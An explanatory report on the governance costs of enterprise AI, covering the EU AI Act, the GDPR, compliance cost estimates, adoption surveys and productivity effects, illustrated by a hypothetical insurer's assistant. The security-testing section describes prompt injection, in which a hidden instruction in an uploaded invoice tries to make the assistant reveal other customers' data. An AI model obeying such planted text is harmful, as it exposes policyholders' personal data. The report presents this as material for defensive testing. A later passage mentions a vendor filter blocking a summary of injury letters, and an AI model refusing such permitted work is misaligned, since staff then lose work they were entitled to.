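# Governance overhead, enterprise AI adoption and investment in safety

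## What is governance overhead, and where does it arise when a firm adopts AI?

Governance overhead is the total burden on a firm of overseeing its use of artificial intelligence (AI). It includes money, staff time, delay while a useful system waits for approval, and lost usefulness when a restriction stops a system from doing something that would have helped. This overhead comes from controls, such as reviews, filters, logs and human sign-offs. Laws, regulators and customer contracts require some controls, and the overhead from these is the firm's compliance cost. Firms choose other controls themselves, and some come built into the products they buy.

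A company that builds an AI model is a developer, and a firm that uses AI in its own work or products is a deployer. A vendor sells or hosts AI for deployers, whether or not it built the model. Most firms are only deployers, and the costs discussed here are mainly theirs. An AI system can leak a customer's medical history or promise insurance cover that a policy does not give, and deployers spend money on controls to make such failures rarer. People disagree about whether firms get enough protection for what they spend, and whether the spending holds back the use of AI. Settling either question requires knowing where the costs fall.

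### The main laws and frameworks

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI, and it classifies uses of AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants' CVs or scoring people for credit, carry the heaviest duties. Chatbots face lighter rules, mainly that people must be told they are dealing with a machine, and most other systems face few new duties or none.

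The heaviest duties under the EU AI Act do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them in an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to its recitals, delays with technical standards and national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards were late, with deadlines missed in April and August 2025 and the first standard published only in October 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). On the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, most of the bans and a duty on staff AI literacy apply from February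 2025, rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and transparency rules from 2 August 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems follow on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. Legislators also softened the literacy duty, so deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

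The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs personal data whatever the technology. A firm needs a legal basis for each use of such data, and a stronger one for health data. It may collect no more than its purpose requires. It must have a written contract with any supplier that processes the data on its behalf, and it must assess the impact in advance where the risk to people is likely to be high. It must normally report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. People also have rights against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. For a firm that buys a chatbot, the GDPR may well mean more work than the AI Act.

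A widely known American counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published it in 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Simons and Broniatowski (2026) argue in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* that a firm can follow the framework in form and get little from it. They distinguish governance activity, such as committees, dashboards and documents, from a real improvement in what an organisation can notice and correct, and both of these from a fall in risk. To test the framework, they had a language model play four roles at a consumer lender, from executive to system owner, and scored 120 responses. The simulated staff easily turned the framework into tasks for their own roles, but the tasks led to lower risk far less reliably. Simulated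 staff are weak evidence about real staff, but the distinction between governance activity and lower risk doesn't depend on them. The size of a firm's overhead measures its effort, not how much safer the firm has become.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, covers similar topics but, as *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) notes, it is certifiable, which means an outside auditor can confirm that a firm meets it. The certificate covers how the firm manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, but does not guarantee the answers of any particular model. Following the standard is voluntary until a large customer requires it in a contract, when it becomes a compliance cost.

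### One assistant, from idea to daily use

A hypothetical mid-sized insurer in the EU sells motor, home and health cover. Its customer-service department wants an assistant that answers policyholders' written questions about what a policy covers, how to make a claim and where a claim stands. The insurer will rent a language model from a vendor and connect it to its own documents. This is an ordinary plan. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance and pensions authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, with heavy reliance on outside suppliers. But only 36% of the reported uses were customer-facing, and Lehtmets notes in a newsletter that 75% of those were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Most of the controls apply between the prototype and daily use.

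A firm must first work out which rules apply. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains that the AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that explains a health policy falls outside this category but would enter it if it began calculating personal premiums, so the insurer has it pass every pricing question to a person. For systems outside the category, the Act adds little beyond disclosure and staff literacy, but older insurance law still applies, and the opinion advises supervisors on how to interpret that law for AI. The insurer grades the assistant by how many customers it affects, how sensitive the data is, how autonomous it is and whether it deals with customers directly. This work takes a compliance officer some days, while the customer-service department waits. It is meant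 to prevent a risky system from receiving only the light checks intended for a harmless one.

The insurer next assesses the vendor. It remains responsible for a system it buys, and EIOPA expects it to find out what the system can do, what its limits are and what data it was trained on. Procurement and security staff send questionnaires, read documentation and negotiate. Much of the delay is spent waiting for the vendor, which may refuse to disclose trade secrets. In that case, the insurer can rely on contract clauses, outside audits or its own tests. Without this work, it might have to answer to customers for a failure that its staff could not have foreseen.

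Each additional AI vendor adds governance work. Costa, who works in consulting, says each vendor needs its own security review, documentation and data-processing agreement, and concludes that vendors multiply the burden. Costa's list shows only that the burden grows in proportion to the number of vendors, but the total can still be considerable. Costa cites a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, run by an investor in OpenAI, in which 81% of the companies used models from three or more families.

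The data and legal review often determines how useful the assistant will be. Policyholders' letters contain addresses, bank details and, in health claims, diagnoses. Lawyers settle the legal basis for using this data, write the impact assessment, and agree with the vendor on where and how long it may keep the data and whether it may train on it. If the data protection officer rules that the assistant may read policy documents but not claims files, one customer is less likely to see another's diagnosis, but the assistant can no longer tell anyone the status of a claim, which was a third of what the department wanted from it.

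Security testing checks whether outsiders can manipulate an AI system. Fraudsters can attack an assistant that reads customers' messages by putting instructions in them. An uploaded repair invoice, for example, might contain a hidden instruction to reveal other people's data. Staff or hired specialists try such attacks before fraudsters do. EIOPA expects insurers to test high-impact uses before release and regularly afterwards, to examine connections with other AI systems, and to have a fallback plan. Testing mostly takes skilled people's time, and the project team has to wait again after each fix.

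Several departments have now handled the file, and someone has to answer for the result. Under the opinion, the board is responsible for the overall use of AI, compliance and audit check that it is lawful, and the data protection officer checks how personal data is handled. An insurer may add an AI officer or a committee. This approval keeps one department from launching a system whose failures would affect the whole company. It costs little but can take a long time. If the committee meets monthly, a file that just misses one meeting waits four weeks for an hour's discussion. Meanwhile, customers keep queuing for human staff.

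Once the assistant is live, the overhead shifts to checking its work. The insurer requires an employee to read every draft before it goes out, to catch invented policy terms. Such false output was the risk that insurers named most often in EIOPA's survey. Suppose an employee needs six minutes to write a reply unaided and two minutes to check a draft, and must rewrite one draft in five from scratch. The average reply then takes 2 + (1/5 × 6) = 3.2 minutes, so the assistant saves 2.8 minutes a reply instead of the six it would save if drafts went out unchecked. Checking and rewriting use up more than half of the gain, but they prevent one customer in five from receiving a faulty answer. Customers must also wait for an employee to be free, so a reply that the assistant could have sent at midnight goes out at nine in the morning.

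Logging causes hardly any delay, but engineers have to build the system and somebody has to read the logs. The system stores each question, the documents the model drew on, the answer and the name of the employee who approved it, so that the insurer can reconstruct a disputed reply or satisfy an auditor. For riskier uses, EIOPA's examples of good records also include the reasons for choosing a technique and, for high-impact applications, the training data. An insurer that rents a model will rarely hold the training data, and the examples allow for other safeguards where full records would be too burdensome. Logs also create a new store of personal data, which the GDPR requires the insurer to protect and eventually delete.

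Sooner or later the assistant will tell a policyholder that flood damage is covered when it is not. Staff must notice the error, correct it, look for other customers who received the same answer, and decide whether to switch the assistant off while engineers repair it. If they do, its users have to queue on the telephone again. These steps are meant to stop the error from being repeated to many more customers. Insurers already have some of the necessary procedures, since EIOPA considers an insurer's ordinary complaints procedure normally sufficient for people whom an AI system has harmed.

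### Sorting the costs

The insurer's governance costs come from the law, its own rules and the restrictions that the vendor has built in. The costs of the vendor's restrictions are easy to overlook because nobody at the insurer chose them. For example, health insurers receive letters that describe violent injuries, and a safety filter might block the AI from summarising one. An employee then does the work by hand, and the insurer's accounts don't record that time as a governance cost.

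How a cost changes as AI use grows matters just as much. An AI policy or an approval committee costs roughly the same whether the insurer runs one assistant or thirty. The insurer has to repeat vendor assessment, legal review and testing for each new system, and human checking for each reply. At two minutes per reply, checking 10,000 replies a month takes 333 hours, and checking 20,000 takes twice as long. Growth therefore spreads the costs per firm and per system over more replies, but the cost of checking each reply stays the same until the insurer is willing to check only a sample.

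| Item | Main source | Behaviour | Felt mainly as |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy, staff training, committee | Own rules, law | Once per firm, with upkeep | Cash |
| Vendor assessment | Own rules, insurance law | Once per system | Delay |
| Data and legal review | Law | Once per system | Delay, lost usefulness |
| Security testing | Law, own rules | Once per system, repeated after changes | Cash, delay |
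| Approval | Own rules | Once per system | Delay |
| Human checking | Own rules | Every use | Cash, lost usefulness |
| Logging | Law, own rules | Every use | Cash |
| Vendor's filters and terms of use | Vendor | Every use | Lost usefulness |
| Incident handling | Law, own rules | Recurring, more with heavier use | Cash, lost usefulness |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. An insurer would test a customer-facing system for security even if no law required it, so the law is responsible only for the testing the insurer would otherwise have skipped. Insurers also employ security teams and complaints staff anyway, so governance overhead includes only the work that AI adds for them. A manager putting a figure on "AI governance" can easily overstate it by counting the whole security team, or understate it by leaving out delay and lost usefulness, which don't appear on any invoice.

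### How many firms use AI

How many firms face such costs depends on how many use AI, and published figures range from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten. The insurer's assistant illustrates why the figures vary. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, asks whether a business that has AI only to automate customer service "uses" it in the same sense as one whose workers need it to make what they sell. For a long time the US Census Bureau counted only something like the second kind of use. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", which was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function instead, and measured adoption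 rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The new wording caused the rise, so figures from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

The 18% figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, of which around 10% responded. Its abstract gives a rate of 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, shows that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms but have 56.2% of employment. As a rough calculation, if 37% of those large firms use AI, the Census rate for spring 2026, and 18% of all other firms do, then 18% of all firms use AI, and those firms have 29% of employment. Higher rates among medium-sized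 and very large firms probably account for the remaining three points.

Surveys of executives give much higher figures. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put AI use at 78%, weighted by employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. A McKinsey survey from mid-2026 put the figure at nearly nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of the survey's 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

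Allen suspects that differences in samples and in the unit of analysis mostly explain the gap between the Census and Atlanta figures. Those differences can explain the gap between 18% and 32%, but they leave the gap between 32% and 78% mostly unexplained, since both of those figures are already weighted by employment. Allen's other explanations must therefore matter more than the note suggests. Census respondents may think only of substantial use, and about a tenth of them do not know whether their firm uses AI. Senior executives may know more, and may also feel some pressure to report that their firm is keeping up. The executive surveys also count light use. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over three years.

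Workers' own answers fall in between. About 41% of the US workforce used generative AI for work in November 2025, some of them at firms that had not adopted it, and 12% used it daily. Payment records avoid the problem of survey wording, but they cover a selected group of businesses. Benaich reports that 55.9% of businesses in data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, paid for AI in September 2026. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses Ramp's records too, but overstates their coverage by reporting that more than half of all businesses paid for AI that month.

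The Census survey remains the best source for the share of US firms that use AI, and Allen treats the Atlanta figure as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work. The Census rate has kept rising, from 17.3% of firms in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's chart of the Bureau's data. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the rate among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys. In finance and insurance, where the customer-service assistant would belong, the Bureau found a rate of 33.9% in May.

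## How much does compliance cost, and which firms pay most?

No firm has yet paid the full cost of the EU AI Act, because its heaviest duties start only in December 2027. The available figures are forecasts. The two most common by far are that the Act adds 17% to the cost of an AI system and that it costs a small firm €400,000. Both trace back to the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), which CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone before the Act had a final text. The two figures measure different things, and people who repeat them usually leave out the conditions under which they apply.

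### The 17%

CEPS and its partners estimated the cost of five requirements that the Commission had outlined in 2020, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. They broke each requirement into small tasks, such as reading the rule, holding a meeting or correcting an error, and used standard tables from the German government to estimate how many minutes each task would take. The tasks came to 343 hours, or about €11,000 at €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. A fifth of a full-time post, security testing and small purchases added €18,300, for a total of €29,277 a year. That is 17.2% of the value of a €170,000 AI system, a reference value derived from price ranges that software firms publish online.

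Some of these choices make the cost look low. The percentage is a yearly cost divided by a one-off price. The extra staff time alone, at €12,800 a year, would come to €64,000 over five years, more than a third of what the system cost to build. Experts at the team's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI. At €64 an hour, the same method gives 31%. The support study also leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, and it counts certification separately. Having an independent body examine one system would cost another €23,000, or 13.5% of the system's value. The final Act spares many developers that expense by letting them assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves.

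Other choices make the cost look high. Any competent developer already tests its system's accuracy and keeps some records, so it would spend part of the €29,277 anyway. Allowing for this, the team cut the figure to €18,629 by 2025, or from 17% to 11%. This adjustment is less well supported than the original 17%, because the team assumed that existing practice could cover at most half of the cost and that other industries would gradually catch up with the IT industry.

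The most important condition is that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which the team assumed to be a tenth of the total. Mueller's press release for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, leaves this condition out. Its total can be reconstructed as 17.2% of the study's higher forecast for all EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025, about €182 billion, which gives €31.3 billion. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had applied the full cost to every AI system and to firms that already met some of the requirements. With both corrections, the study's tables give €2.4 billion for the same five years. Including certification raises this to €4.4 billion, about a seventh of Mueller's total.

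CEPS was right about the error, but its smaller total also rests on an assumption, that 10% of AI systems are high-risk. If the share were 20%, the total would double. Mueller argued that more than a third of the economy outside finance fell into high-risk sectors. CEPS replied that the Act lists particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide admissions, but not everything a school might buy. That supports a share well below a third, though it doesn't establish 10%.

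### The €400,000

The larger figure comes from interviews with one specialist in health software, Koen Cobbaert of Philips. He described a company with 100 employees that brings a single medical device to market and has no quality management system (a documented and audited set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting products). Setting up such a system costs €80,000 to €160,000. Audits, an information security system, training and paperwork for the device bring the one-off cost to between €193,000 and €330,050. Keeping everything up to date costs €71,400 a year, most of it the salary of one full-time employee. The first year therefore costs between €264,400 and €401,450. At the study's workshop, six of the eleven people who answered found these numbers the most realistic.

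CEPS later complained, unfairly, that Mueller had reached €400,000 by adding two of its figures together, since the study itself prints the sum, €401,450, in its discussion of smaller enterprises. CEPS's better objection is that only a firm without a quality management system pays the full amount. For a firm that already has one, the one-off cost falls to between €117,750 and €174,800. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff considered it "misleading" to count such systems at all, since most companies that make AI already have one. This may be true of large companies, but CEPS expected small ones to be less likely to have one.

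Mueller also calculated that €400,000 would take about 40% of the profit of a business with a €10 million turnover. This assumes a 10% profit margin and compares the worst-case first-year cost with an ordinary year's profit. From the second year the cost falls to €71,400 a year, or about 7% of profit, and a second product adds €13,000 to €37,500 in paperwork and review. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, repeated the 40% figure and described Mueller's €10 million business as the average European small or medium-sized one. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), an academic study of how firms might sidestep the Act, gives €400,000 and 17% as two ways of stating the same cost, but they match only for a system worth about €2.4 million.

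Most deployers will not pay either cost directly. The insurer's customer-service assistant is not high-risk, so neither figure applies to it. If the insurer bought a ready-made system to price life insurance, the developer would have to do most of the compliance work and would try to recover the cost through the system's price. The insurer would come much closer to paying directly if it commissioned its own system, because the study team counted buyers of customised systems as co-developers.

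### The official estimates

The Commission forecast much lower costs than its contractor did. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, equal to at most 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2–5% for verification. The support study's figure for 2025, assuming rapid growth in AI investment, was €1.45 billion. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, attribute part of the gap to the Commission leaving out some categories of cost, though it used the study as its main source. For one application, the European Commission's *Impact assessment* estimates that meeting the requirements costs €6,000 to €7,000 once and €5,000 to €8,000 a year, and that verification costs €3,000 to €7,500. The verification range is the same as the study's estimate for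 just one item, an outside body's review of a product's documents, and it excludes the cost of building a quality management system. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, gave a draft of the impact assessment a negative opinion.

The newest official numbers are for savings. In its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission estimated that simplifying the Act would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It did no impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were technical and left no real options to compare. Eunews (2025) reported that relief for small firms and small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger, would account for at least €225 million a year. The European Commission also gives a much bigger figure of up to €5 billion in one-off savings by 2029, but that includes changes to data and cybersecurity law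 as well as the AI Act.

These savings are hard to reconcile with the 2021 forecast. If the whole Act was going to cost firms €100 million to €500 million, relief for some of them is unlikely to save €225 million every year. Legislators added duties after 2021, including rules for general-purpose models, and the two calculations may cover different periods. But the most likely explanation is that the original forecast was too low. The savings estimate is no more certain, and it describes the Commission's proposal, which legislators then changed.

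*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the adopted changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has mostly bought time. Firms will still have to pay to comply, but the extra time is useful to them. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a firm needs six to twelve months to implement a single technical standard, and the European standards bodies were planning about 35. A firm that had to comply before the standards existed would have had to guess at their content and then pay again to correct its guesses.

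### What the GDPR cost

Europe has more experience with the GDPR, but the early cost figures for it were no better. According to Voss, the Commission's advance assessment counted firms' savings from having one set of rules across the EU but not their compliance costs. Other estimates varied widely. The support study lists a 2013 academic forecast of €3,000 to €7,200 a year for an average small or medium-sized firm. It also lists a 2020 survey, published by the privacy software vendor DataGrail, in which 74% of such firms reported spending more than $100,000.

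Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. The EU firms came to store 26% less data and do 15% less processing than the American firms. The researchers inferred from these changes that the law had acted like a 20% rise in the price of data, but they estimated that firms' total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

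A 26% fall in data storage is compatible with a small rise in costs because data is a small part of what most firms pay for. When an input becomes more expensive, a firm's total costs rise by roughly the input's share of those costs multiplied by the percentage rise in its price. Suppose a firm spends €10 million a year, of which €200,000, or 2%, goes on data. If data becomes 20% more expensive, the firm can carry on as before for an extra €40,000, or 0.4% of its costs. It will probably pay less than that by deleting the data it needs least, such as old web logs that nobody reads. The 26% reflects how strongly firms reacted to the higher price, and they lost little by cutting so much if much of the data was worth little. The reaction had limits because firms use data and computing power together and can't easily replace one with the other, which is also why processing fell along with storage.

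The method misses fixed costs because it infers the burden from how much data firms keep. A data protection officer's salary, for example, is the same whether the firm stores a lot of data or a little, so it doesn't show up in cloud records.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies that depended more on European customers with those that depended less, before and after 2018, and found that the GDPR had reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1%. At a profit margin of 10%, that equals about 0.2% of revenue, which is consistent with the cloud evidence. But the estimate is sensitive to method. An earlier version of the paper, written with Chen in 2022, put the fall at 8% for all exposed companies. In that version, the fall was nearly twice as large for small technology companies, while the biggest technology companies were hardly affected.

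These results are the best available guide to the AI Act's likely costs, though an imperfect one. The GDPR applies to almost every firm that handles personal data, whereas the heaviest parts of the AI Act apply to a minority of systems. The average cost across all firms should therefore be lower under the AI Act, but the cost to the firms it covers could easily be higher.

### Why size matters

Some compliance work costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. A requirement that costs €200,000 takes 2% of revenue at a company with €10 million in sales and 0.02% at one with €1 billion. The smaller company has to charge more, earn less or stay out of the market.

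The study team applied this reasoning to Cobbaert's figures. It treated half of most set-up and audit costs, and all of the running costs, as the same for every firm, and let the rest grow with the number of employees. Its formula gives these costs for the first year of a firm with one product and no quality management system:

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
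| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

In the table, a firm with ten employees pays more than six times as much per head as a firm with a hundred. This follows from the assumption about fixed costs, so the table illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated how much of their wage bill American firms spend on complying with regulation in general. They combined records of the jobs in American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of the tasks each occupation involves. The average share was 1.34%. It rose with firm size, peaked at around 500 employees and then fell. Fixed costs alone would not produce this pattern, because they would make the share highest in the smallest firms and lower it steadily as firms grew.

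Exemptions are a plausible reason. Many American rules apply only above a certain number of employees, so a firm takes on new duties as it grows. At 500 employees it has lost most of the exemptions but still has few people over whom to spread the cost. However, the finding probably understates the burden on small firms, because it counts the wages of a firm's own staff. Small firms more often pay an outside lawyer, according to a start-up representative consulted for the EU study. Some small firms may also comply less because inspectors rarely visit them, which reduces what they spend but not what full compliance would cost.

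Whether European AI rules produce the same hump depends on how much they exempt small firms. The GDPR exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, but not if they handle personal data regularly, as nearly every business does. The AI Act offers small firms simpler documentation and lower fines, but they must still meet the high-risk requirements. In 2021 the European Commission defended applying these requirements to small firms on the grounds that a small software company can affect millions of people. It accepted that small developers of high-risk systems would bear similar costs to large ones. The simple fixed-cost model therefore fits these developers better than it fits the average small American firm.

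Mid-sized European firms had neither advantage under the original Act. A developer with 400 employees was too big for the relief but far smaller than its competitors. The omnibus proposal extended some of the relief to small mid-caps, which Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* describes as companies with up to 750 people and €150 million in turnover. That range includes the size at which Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic found the heaviest burden, so the extension at least covers the right firms. However, a company that grows past 750 people will face the same problem.

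### More vendors, more assessments

Deployers can also raise their costs by buying from several vendors. Costa points out that AI developers describe their models in different formats and offer different contract terms on how long they keep data, where they keep it and whether they train on it. A firm can therefore reuse little of its assessment of one vendor when it assesses the next.

Adding vendors creates much more work if a firm lets the same task run on different models. Suppose an assessment takes 40 hours per vendor, and testing takes 15 hours for each combination of a task and a model. A firm with ten tasks and one vendor needs 40 + (10 × 15) = 190 hours. With three vendors, and each task tied to one of them, it needs 120 + 150 = 270 hours. If any task can go to any of the three, the firm has 30 combinations to test and needs 120 + 450 = 570 hours. Firms do have reasons to work this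 way. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, began with only OpenAI's models. Costa reports that seven models, three of them from other developers, then beat Harvey's original system in the company's own tests, and Harvey now sends tasks to models from three developers.

At €100 an hour, 570 hours of assessments would cost €57,000. The very large companies in the survey that Costa cites each spend about $7 million a year on language models, so the assessments would add less than 1% to that spending. A firm that spends €50,000 a year on AI would pay more for the assessments than for the AI. It can reduce this cost by staying with one vendor, if it is willing to use a weaker model for some of its work.

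## Does oversight help explain why AI's productivity gains are slow to appear?

Oversight probably holds back some of the gains from AI. The evidence is clearest in software development, where AI produces code faster than people can review it. There is much less evidence that oversight explains why AI has had little visible effect on productivity across the economy. Most firms still use AI lightly, which would keep the gains small even without oversight.

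Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the 2.2% average the Bureau gave earlier in 2026 for the current business cycle. The 3.6% in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is the quarter's growth of about 0.9% converted to an annual rate. Such rates swing widely, and the one for the third quarter of 2025 was 5.2%. The exchange operator CME Group puts full-year growth at 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, a pattern that doesn't match the steady rise in AI use.

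Productivity in the information sector, which includes software companies, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but it can't establish the cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on productivity growth in the whole economy appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

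### The productivity paradox

Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers. Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*).

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) lists four explanations that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson proposed in 1993 for why productivity gains from computers were slow to appear. Statisticians may have missed some of the gains, for example when a computer improved a service without making it cheaper. Firms may have needed time to learn. One firm's gain may have been another's loss, as when a bank with better software wins customers from a competitor without raising the industry's total output. Or managers may have spent the money badly. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) examined a simpler possibility, that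 computers were less widespread than they seemed, because they made up a small share of the capital stock.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traced part of the 1990s acceleration in productivity to industries where firms had reorganised production around new technology. This supports the view that firms needed time to reorganise. Oversight of AI could be part of the same slow process if firms spend the time designing controls that let them use AI more widely, but it could also be mismanagement, as when a committee spends months reviewing a harmless system.

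### The J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains the delay with a theory of measurement. To get much out of a technology like electricity or AI, a firm has to change its procedures and retrain its staff. Factories took a generation to rearrange their layouts around electric power. A firm's accounts record the machines it buys but rarely the new procedures, which are an intangible investment. Statistics therefore count the hours employees spend building procedures as an input but leave the procedures themselves out of output.

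A simplified version of the model needs only one line:

Recorded output per worker = a(1 − s) + rU/L

Here *a* is what a worker produces in a year of ordinary work, *s* is the share of staff time spent building unrecorded assets, *U* is the value of the assets built so far, *r* is their yearly return and *L* is the number of workers. At the start there are no assets, so recorded output per worker is a(1 − s), which is less than *a*. Once the building work ends, *s* is zero and recorded output per worker is a + rU/L, which is more than *a*. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like the letter J.

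Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce €100,000 a year. Five of them spend a year building review procedures for AI, which involves writing test questions, working out which kinds of output need a human check and training their colleagues. Recorded output falls from €10 million to €9.5 million, or €95,000 per employee. The firm has gained procedures that cost €500,000 to build, but they don't appear in its accounts. The next year the five return to their old jobs, and the procedures let the firm use AI for work it had considered too risky. If this adds €400,000 a year, recorded output per employee rises to €104,000, and the procedures pay for themselves after 15 months of use.

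The recovery depends on those five people returning to their old jobs. If some employees have to check AI output permanently, the firm loses what they would otherwise have produced.

| Stage | Staff building procedures | Staff checking output | Recorded output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 0 | €100,000 |
| Building the procedures | 5 | 0 | €95,000 |
| AI in use, no human checking | 0 | 0 | €104,000 |
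| AI in use, some checking | 0 | 2 | €102,000 |
| AI in use, heavy checking | 0 | 5 | €99,000 |

With four people checking, output per employee only returns to its original level, and with five it stays permanently below that level. Heavy checking may still be worthwhile if it prevents expensive mistakes, but that benefit will not appear as higher output per employee.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) also derived the error in national productivity growth. For a single type of capital, true growth exceeds measured growth by:

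(unrecorded investment per euro of recorded investment) × (recorded investment as a share of output) × (growth rate of investment − growth rate of the capital stock)

The formula applies to total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together. Suppose firms put two euros of unrecorded work into AI for every euro of recorded investment, recorded AI investment is 1% of output, and investment grows 30 percentage points faster than the capital stock. The error in measured growth is then 2 × 0.01 × 30, or 0.6 percentage points a year. If a tenth of the unrecorded work goes into building controls, oversight accounts for 0.06 points of that error. An effect this small would be hard to detect in national statistics, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest revision changed average growth over the cycle by 0.2 points. The error disappears once investment and the capital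 stock grow at the same rate, even if firms keep investing.

Nobody can observe unrecorded investment directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred it from share prices. When investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, its procedures and skills may account for some of the difference. They calculated that true productivity was 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017 because of unrecorded investment connected with computer hardware and software. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so the figure could be too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the effects for AI were still small but growing.

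### How much firms have gained so far

Few of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen any effect of AI on their firms, but on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They expected about half of this gain to come from higher output and half from employing fewer people.

Light use is enough to explain why so few saw an effect. If AI made the executives a third faster during the 1.5 hours a week they used it, it would save them half an hour, or a little over 1% of a 40-hour week. Few people would notice a change of that size in their own work, and fewer still in the results of a whole firm. Other employees may use AI more than executives do, but the estimated saving is small even before subtracting any time spent on oversight.

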